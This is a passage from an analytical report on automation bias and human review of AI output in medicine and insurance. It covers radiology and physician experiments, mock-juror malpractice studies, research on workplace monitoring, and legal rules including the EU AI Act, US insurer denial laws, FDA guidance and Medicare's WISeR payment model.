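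One study in that report did not vary accountability, but it gives an idea of how much students relied on the aid. Half of the 80 students had the aid, which failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted on six other events, and students followed them 3.9 times on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

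In the 2000 experiment, the researchers varied what students were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Both kinds of accountability cover the mistakes people make when they trust the aid too much, whereas accountability for speed alone would give a student no reason to check the gauges. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had earlier reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

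In *Automation bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling some professional pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers looked for this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

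The instruction may have added little for the pilots because they already answer to an airline and to their passengers, while a student in a laboratory has little at stake until a researcher asks for an explanation. Clinicians are more like the pilots, so a hospital that only announces that accuracy matters should probably expect less improvement than the student experiment suggests.

### Radiologists who thought the AI result would stay on file

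A permanent record gives doctors a more realistic reason to feel accountable. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. At each reading, the radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

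The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI but that a member of the research team had chosen. The results were wrong for 12 X-rays, labelling four with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal". In one of these three sessions, the radiologists believed nobody would save the AI results. In the other two, they believed the results would stay in the patient's file, and in one of those a box also marked the suspicious area. One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story, so the analysis included only the other five.

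| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | Needless follow-up when the AI result was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results caused most of the added errors, whether or not they were kept on file. Keeping them raised the rates of missed cancers and needless follow-up by about six percentage points each, but only the increase in needless follow-up was statistically significant. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions, so the increase in needless follow-up amounts to about two decisions. For missed cancers, the difference is about one decision out of 20. The box seems to have helped more than deletion did, but the session with the box always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

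Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists feel legally safer agreeing with an AI result that is on record. This is most plausible when the result is "abnormal", because if a radiologist dismisses it and the patient turns out to have cancer, the AI's warning is on file. Ordering a scan after a "normal" result carries hardly any legal risk. Fear of lawsuits should therefore increase needless follow-up more than missed cancers. The significance tests fit this pattern, but the two differences were about the same size, so the experiment is too small to confirm it.

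In every session, the radiologists also believed that the researchers would compare their performance with their colleagues'. As in the Lahore trials, expecting scrutiny did not prevent automation bias. The experiment did not involve real patients or legal risk, and a record that could be used in court might have a larger effect.

Deleting the AI results would remove the evidence needed to detect automation bias, because an employer can't calculate a reviewer's catch rate without knowing what the AI result was. But according to the 2026 paper *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the images, and this may make radiologists slightly more likely to agree with them. As a compromise, hospitals could keep the results in a separate audit file. That would reassure radiologists only if they trusted that the file would not be used against them in a lawsuit,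 which an employer may be unable to promise.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

The fear of being sued has some basis. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports on an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in recent radiology cases averaged $344,197. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

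Bernstein and another team tested whether AI worsens a radiologist's legal position, and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In another, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

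In every version of the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. About 56% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and almost 75% when the AI had found it. The difference between 50% and 56% could easily be due to chance, but the rise to almost 75% is much too large for that.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect a radiologist who thinks a scan is normal but isn't certain. Let c be the cost to the radiologist of ordering a needless follow-up test, and L the expected cost of missing a real bleed. A radiologist who considered only these costs would order the test if the chance of a bleed was higher than:

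c ÷ (c + L)

Suppose that without AI, the radiologist's loss from a missed bleed (L) is 19 times the loss from a needless test (c). The threshold for ordering a test is then a 5% probability of a bleed. If L rises in proportion to the share of jurors who side with the patient, it becomes about 25 times c after an AI flag, and the threshold falls to 3.8%. The radiologist would then test some patients purely because the flag is on record, in addition to any whose tests are justified by the medical information in the flag.

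If the AI finds nothing, the same calculation raises the threshold to 5.6%, because jurors were slightly more lenient when the AI had also missed the bleed. The radiologist would then have a little less reason to search for bleeds the AI missed. But the difference in leniency may be due to chance, so this effect on the incentive is much less certain.

The calculation exaggerates how much lawsuits matter to radiologists, because they also care about patients and most have insurance. The experiment measured jurors' opinions and did not observe radiologists at work. Most malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers negotiating a settlement presumably consider what a jury would do.

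Another experiment suggests that people are also fairly forgiving of doctors who follow AI recommendations. Researchers asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice on treatment. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that they concluded doctors who accept advice to use a non-standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. If so, the law may do little to discourage doctors from following bad advice, even though it punishes them for rejecting good advice.

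### Error rates and a first look without AI

Bernstein's team found that jurors were less likely to side against radiologists if told about the AI's errors. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to a third if they knew the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think AI is "magic", but sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicted it once they know it makes mistakes.

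Most flags for a rare condition can be wrong even if the software is good. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI correctly classifies 90% of both the abnormal and the normal scans. It flags 27 real bleeds and 97 normal scans, so 78% of its flags are wrong, and a radiologist has to dismiss most of them to do the job properly. A jury that hears only about a correct flag that the radiologist dismissed gets a misleading picture of the radiologist's work. An employer that audits its software can show the jury how often the flags are wrong, so tracking the AI's errors could make reviewers more willing to override it.

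Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI result also affects jurors. In a follow-up published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 people considered the same brain bleed case, in which the radiologist dismissed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Half were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. The others were told that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading.

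The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. Since the mistake and the harm were identical, the jurors must have been judging the process. The rate after two readings is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment without AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. But this compares two different groups of jurors.

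Reading every scan twice takes time. Bernstein, interviewed for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), called this a trade-off that each practice has to resolve for itself. A practice that scored its radiologists on time per scan would penalize the habit that protects them in court. Radiologists may also avoid legal risk by accepting every AI flag. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird summarizes the incentive as "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". Baird points out that patients then go through unnecessary tests, which everyone pays for.

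Keeping records can therefore help or harm a reviewer. A record showing only that the reviewer disagreed with the AI is dangerous for the reviewer if the AI turns out to be right. A time-stamped first reading, entered before the AI result appeared, would be evidence of independent judgement and would also let an employer measure automation bias by Goddard's strict definition.

### Reminding doctors of their responsibility when they disagree with AI

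Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for the AI's mistakes. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested how such arrangements affect doctors' decisions.

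Their trial randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed 96 of them, 24 in each group. Three groups read a statement about how physicians and AI developers would divide responsibility:

- With full responsibility, the physician carried all of it.
- With equal responsibility, the physician and the developers shared it equally.
- With dynamic responsibility, the system reminded physicians that they were accountable at the points where they and the AI disagreed.

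The control group got no responsibility statement. For each of ten written cases from the Chinese medical licensing examination, every physician gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence before seeing ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they differed, the physician saw a prompt that matched the group's responsibility statement and could then revise or keep the diagnosis.

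| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made almost no difference, perhaps because the control physicians already assumed they were responsible. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but that result was not quite statistically significant. Equal responsibility clearly made physicians' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

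Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility put less effort into checking, although they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. If they are right, moving liability from doctors to developers, as the critics in The Lancet propose, could make doctors less careful. But the trial used a hypothetical arrangement in an online task. It also could not show whether developers would build safer software if they had to pay for its errors, as they might.

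Physicians with equal or dynamic responsibility agreed with ChatGPT and revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, and did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Yet the accuracy of these two groups differed by 22 points after they saw the advice, although all the groups had been about equally accurate beforehand. Liu and Wu's results do not separate the cases in which ChatGPT was right from those in which it was wrong, so it is unclear whether dynamic responsibility helped physicians reject wrong advice, accept correct advice, or both.

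Other reasons for caution are that the groups were small and that the researchers registered the trial in a clinical trial registry only afterwards, though they had recorded their plan elsewhere before it began. The confidence gap of 0.040 is also suspiciously low. Each physician had only ten cases, so chance alone would usually create an average gap of about 0.1, even among physicians who knew exactly how good they were. Overconfidence in some physicians may have cancelled out underconfidence in others.

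Even if the result holds, the reminder works only when the physician disagrees with the AI. Physicians in the trial had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI output. A reviewer who sees the output first and accepts it would not trigger the reminder, so it would not appear when automation bias is strongest. Like the coloured signals in the Lahore nudge trial, the reminder might also lose its effect once doctors had seen it hundreds of times, as Liu and Wu acknowledge.

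### Electronic monitoring in other jobs

Research on electronic monitoring at work covers many more people, but mostly in very different jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. The table shows how monitoring correlated with performance and stress, grouped by the reason employers or researchers gave for the monitoring. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 is the strongest possible.

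| Reason for monitoring | Performance (95% confidence interval) | Stress (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal, profit or preventing losses | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) |
| Administration or safety | 0.16 (0.01 to 0.30) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| None given | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.05) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| All monitoring | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |

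Monitoring is associated with more stress whatever its purpose, and its correlation with performance is close to zero. Monitoring for safety looks more promising than monitoring without a stated reason, but the confidence intervals overlap. In the final version of their analysis, published in 2022 with more studies, Ravid and colleagues also found higher stress and no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

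*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reached a similar conclusion in a separate analysis. Across 70 samples, monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.11 with stress. Monitored workers were also slightly more likely to harm their employer, for example by deliberately working slowly. Performance targets seemed to worsen the effects on stress and job satisfaction. Some newer results are more favourable. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) surveyed 223 employees in China and linked monitoring to better performance, but a survey can't rule out that better-run companies both monitor more and perform better.

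None of these studies measured how well people catch a computer's mistakes. Siegel and colleagues note that field studies were concentrated in call centres, and that in one laboratory study students put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes. An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions, and filming, for example, made colonoscopy doctors more careful. Nobody seems to have done a similar study comparing monitored and unmonitored clinicians who review AI output.

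### Judging the process, the outcome or agreement

Skitka's students showed less automation bias when they were judged on outcomes, but the researchers could score every response. Malpractice suits cover only cases that ended badly, and patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan. Malpractice liability therefore gives reviewers a reason to accept a wrong "abnormal" result. An audit that counts both missed findings and needless tests gives them a reason to look for both kinds of error, but it needs a reference standard.

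Process is easier to judge, but asking reviewers for their reasons may achieve little. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) ran two experiments, neither involving AI, in which participants had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. This did not change their accuracy, but it made them less confident. If reviewers react the same way, having to justify every override on a form could make them doubt their correct overrides without preventing wrong ones.

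Requiring a first answer before the AI output appears is a bigger change, because it gives the reviewer something to compare with the output. Mock jurors view this step favorably, and the only responsibility structure that improved accuracy in Liu and Wu's trial depended on it. Reviewers can still cheat by entering "normal" after two seconds. An employer would therefore have to compare first answers with the reference standard periodically, so judging the process well also requires some information about outcomes.

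How often a clinician agrees with the AI is easy to measure but a poor guide to quality. An employer who compared the equal and dynamic groups by how often they agreed with ChatGPT would have seen little difference between physicians who were right half the time and those who were right 72% of the time. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that keeping a record, even with no target attached, may make reviewers slightly more likely to agree with the AI.

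The experiments compared here used different people and tasks. A direct test would give all reviewers the same outputs, some of them wrong, and tell one group that managers would judge their accuracy, another that managers would judge how they worked, and a third that managers would count their disagreements with the AI. Distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 70% would again take about 360 reviews of wrong outputs per group. If each person reviewed ten wrong outputs, each group would need somewhat more than 36 reviewers, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

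## Legal requirements for human review of AI decisions

Several rules already require a person to review an algorithm's output, and most specify who that person must be. Few define how thorough the review has to be, and none of those in the table requires employers to measure how many errors each reviewer catches. Older federal rules for Pap smears and mammograms do require figures on individual readers, but they were not written for AI.

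| Rule | Who must review | What counts as review | Measuring or paying the individual reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People with suitable competence, training and authority | Being able to understand, disregard or reverse the output | No measure required |
| Medicare Advantage | For denials, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise | Considering the patient's own history and records | No measure required |
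| California's SB 1120 | For denials, a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Deciding on the patient's individual circumstances | No measure required |
| Most US employer health plans | For appeals on medical grounds, the plan must consult a suitable health professional | A fresh look at the claim | Pay and promotion must not depend on how likely the reviewer is to support denials |
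| FDA guidance on decision support | The clinician using the software | Being able to check the basis for a recommendation | No measure required |
| Medicare's WISeR model | For denials, a licensed clinician with relevant expertise | Confirming that the request fails Medicare's criteria | Medicare scores the company |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can stay aware of this bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Under Article 26, the hospital or other organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

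The results of the AI-trained physicians in the first Lahore trial suggest that awareness is a weak protection. The requirement that reviewers have authority could matter more. Some naviHealth coordinators said they risked dismissal if they departed from a prediction. A reviewer in that position arguably lacks the authority to override the prediction, even with an override button on the screen. No court has tested this reading, because these duties do not apply yet.

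The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Emergency triage software belongs to the first group. Much of the software that reads scans belongs to the second because it counts as a medical device.

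### Denials by US health insurers

American rules are more specific about denials of coverage. Before a Medicare Advantage plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with expertise in that kind of care must review the decision. Since 2024, plans have also had to consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care but may not end coverage on the prediction alone.

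UnitedHealth says naviHealth works this way. But the rule covers only the final decision, not targets like naviHealth's for the coordinators who decide which cases a medical director sees.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers that the state regulates. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and it may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The insurer must periodically review how well the software performs, but the law does not require it to review how well its medical directors catch the software's mistakes.

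Other states followed in 2025. Texas prohibited automated systems from making a denial, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, comes closest to defining a real review because it requires the medical director to examine each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A director who only pastes in the suggested reasons would break this rule, but the denial would look the same as a careful one. A log showing that the review took a few seconds would be better evidence. State laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans or employers' self-funded health plans.

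The rules on pay also have a gap. Most employer plans may not hire, pay or promote a claims reviewer according to how likely that person is to support denials. In Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, managed care plans may not pay reviewers in a way that encourages them to deny necessary care. Both rules clearly prohibit a bonus for each denial. A speed score like Cigna's is much harder to challenge under them because it counted cases regardless of the decision, even if, as Debby Day argued, denying was quicker.

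### FDA guidance on decision support software

The FDA regulates products, so its guidance affects reviewers only indirectly. US law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images is not exempt.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA gave automation bias as a reason to interpret this exemption narrowly. It argued that people are more likely to over-rely on software when it gives a single, specific answer instead of a list of options, or when they have little time. Software that gave one answer or supported urgent decisions therefore generally counted as a device. Under the January 2026 version, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one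 option is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

The evidence for the stricter position was mixed, because radiologists in the trial of language model formats did worse with a list of alternatives when the advice was wrong. Still, the change lets more software reach clinicians without FDA review, which makes it more important that they notice its mistakes.

### How Medicare's WISeR model works

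Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 CMS began testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A single technology company handles each state, and the test runs until the end of 2031.

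CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. A doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records. A doctor who prefers not to ask can treat the patient first, but Medicare then holds the claim until the company has reviewed it.
2. The company uses software and clinicians to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage criteria.
3. If the request seems to fail, a clinician must conduct a medical review and confirm this before the company denies it.
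4. The company should normally decide within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.
5. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician in the relevant specialty. The doctor can also provide the treatment anyway and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay.

According to CMS's call for applications, software can approve a request without a clinician, so human review is meant to catch wrong denials, not wrong approvals. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients. But a clinician asked to "confirm" that a request fails starts from a proposed denial, much as Cigna's medical directors started from a nurse's recommendation.

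### How WISeR pays the companies

A company earns nothing for an approval. For a denial that stands, it receives:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × q

B is the average amount Medicare pays in that region when a patient has the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount d accounts for money Medicare would have saved anyway, and equals the proportion of claims for the service that its ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The multiplier q depends on the company's quality score, which includes accuracy and timeliness.

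Suppose B is $1,000 and d is 3%.

| Quality score | Multiplier (q) | Payment per denial |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 100% | 100% | $242.50 |
| 60% to 84% | 95% | $230.38 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $218.25 |

The worst score reduces the company's income by a tenth. The company could make up the loss with about 11% more denials (1 ÷ 0.9), so the multiplier alone is a weak deterrent. If the company reviewed the patient's claim after the service instead of a request in advance, the formula would be the same, except that B would be the amount Medicare would have paid for the claim.

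By contrast, Medicare pays its ordinary contractors the cost of their reviews, according to an opinion by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reprinted on congress.wiki (2026), so they gain nothing from an extra denial. Medicaid's federal rules, which CMS also runs, bar plans from rewarding reviewers, whether people or companies, for denying necessary care.

### CMS's reply to the charge of a conflict of interest

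CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that its method of paying companies discourages wrong denials. CMS audits decisions, counts errors in the quality score and can remove a company that makes too many. The company bears the cost of every resubmission, and it loses the payment if the doctor wins approval or an appeal. It also receives only one payment per patient, however often the doctor resubmits.

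These safeguards reduce the profit from a wrong denial but may not eliminate it. If r is the chance that a resubmission or appeal reverses the denial, the company can expect:

(1 − r) × payment − cost of handling the challenges

With a payment of $242.50 and an even chance of reversal, a wrong denial earns the company about $121 on average before those costs. It becomes unprofitable only if challenges are common or expensive to handle. To appeal, the doctor must also provide the treatment first, without knowing whether Medicare will pay. If a patient gives up, the company keeps its full payment. As with naviHealth, the appeals provide little information about these patients.

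Despite the limit of one payment, the company could be paid a second time for denying the same service to the same patient, because the participant guide counts a request made 120 days or more after the first decision as new.

Audits are a better safeguard because they do not depend on patients complaining. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS can also withhold all payment for poor performance, a far larger penalty than 10%. How well audits work depends on how many denials CMS checks and whether it picks them at random.

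The safeguards also apply to each company as a whole rather than to its individual clinicians. CMS requires disclosure of the owners' financial interests and a conflict-of-interest policy for the governing body, but the guide contains no rule on how companies score or pay the clinicians who confirm denials. A company could pay them a fixed salary and audit their accuracy, or give them a few minutes per case and question those who reject too many proposed denials. Either way, companies have a reason to track speed, because late decisions lower the quality score.

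CMS plans to more closely measure the doctors who send requests. Those with at least ten requests and a 90% approval rate can become exempt from review, and CMS expects companies to send doctors quarterly figures on their own performance.

### The first year of WISeR

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records on the programme. According to EFF, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved. These numbers alone don't show that the denials were wrong, because CMS chose services that it believed doctors overused. But Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes a letter in which CMS told Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions".

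Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* states that a board-certified physician reviews every denial. This could be true even if those physicians accept nearly everything the software proposes.

Data from Texas give a rough idea of how often human review changes the outcome. The companies' approval rate there rose from 62% initially to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit and that the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) summarized. If both figures describe the same requests, reviewers approved 58% of those not approved at first (22 ÷ 38), which would be far from rubber-stamping. However, some of these approvals may have followed a resubmission with better records, and those would be little evidence that reviewers are willing to overrule the software. The final rate was still below the 92% national average for Medicare Advantage, which covers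 a different mix of services.

In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready yet and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. High approval rates there in the first weeks would therefore not be evidence of how well its reviewers performed.

Delays are better documented than wrong denials. Hanson reports that in February CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he had to make a second trip. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and some said they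 had since fixed the problems.

WISeR seems to reduce treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarizes a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett of the programme's first six months. Compared with other states, steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services did not change significantly. The data included patients without Medicare, so the fall among those subject to WISeR may have been larger. The study could not distinguish patients who avoided a useless procedure from those who missed one they needed, and a company paid for denials would profit in either case.

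The Senate narrowly voted in July against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but Congress left the ban out of the temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### Limits on monitoring reviewers

None of these rules prevents employers from measuring reviewers, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how they do it. An employer needs a specific purpose and a legal basis for collecting data on staff. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees can't freely refuse. The employer may collect only what the purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary. A hospital that logs review times to plan shifts can't simply reuse them to discipline slow radiologists.

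The AI Act will require organizations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but it may take several years of results to distinguish a breast screening reader's poor performance from bad luck. The GDPR allows employers to keep data that long if they can justify it. The need for several years of results is a good reason to keep accuracy data, but a poor reason to keep second-by-second records of activity.

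Reviewers in Europe can also ask to see the data held on them, so someone in Day's position could at least demand any figures the employer kept on appeals against their decisions.

The GDPR also generally prohibits basing decisions that seriously affect a person, such as dismissal, solely on automated processing. Regulators recognise human involvement only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers it properly, so a routine signature is not enough. A manager who receives an automatic warning about a reviewer therefore has to check it, much as the reviewer should check the algorithm's output. If AI produces the reviewer's score, the AI Act will treat that system as high-risk too, because it evaluates workers. In Germany, employers with a works council also need its agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor performance.

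American employers have more freedom. New York, for example, requires written notice of electronic monitoring but does not restrict how employers use the results. US reviewers may worry more about lawsuits, but a 2005 federal law offers some protection. It keeps certain safety analyses out of court if a hospital prepares them for a registered patient safety organization. The results of a planted-error test could qualify, but an AI finding stored with the patient's scan would not, because the law excludes medical records. A hospital that collected planted-error results for staff appraisals would probably lose the protection, so it may have to choose between using them to learn from mistakes and using them to appraise staff.
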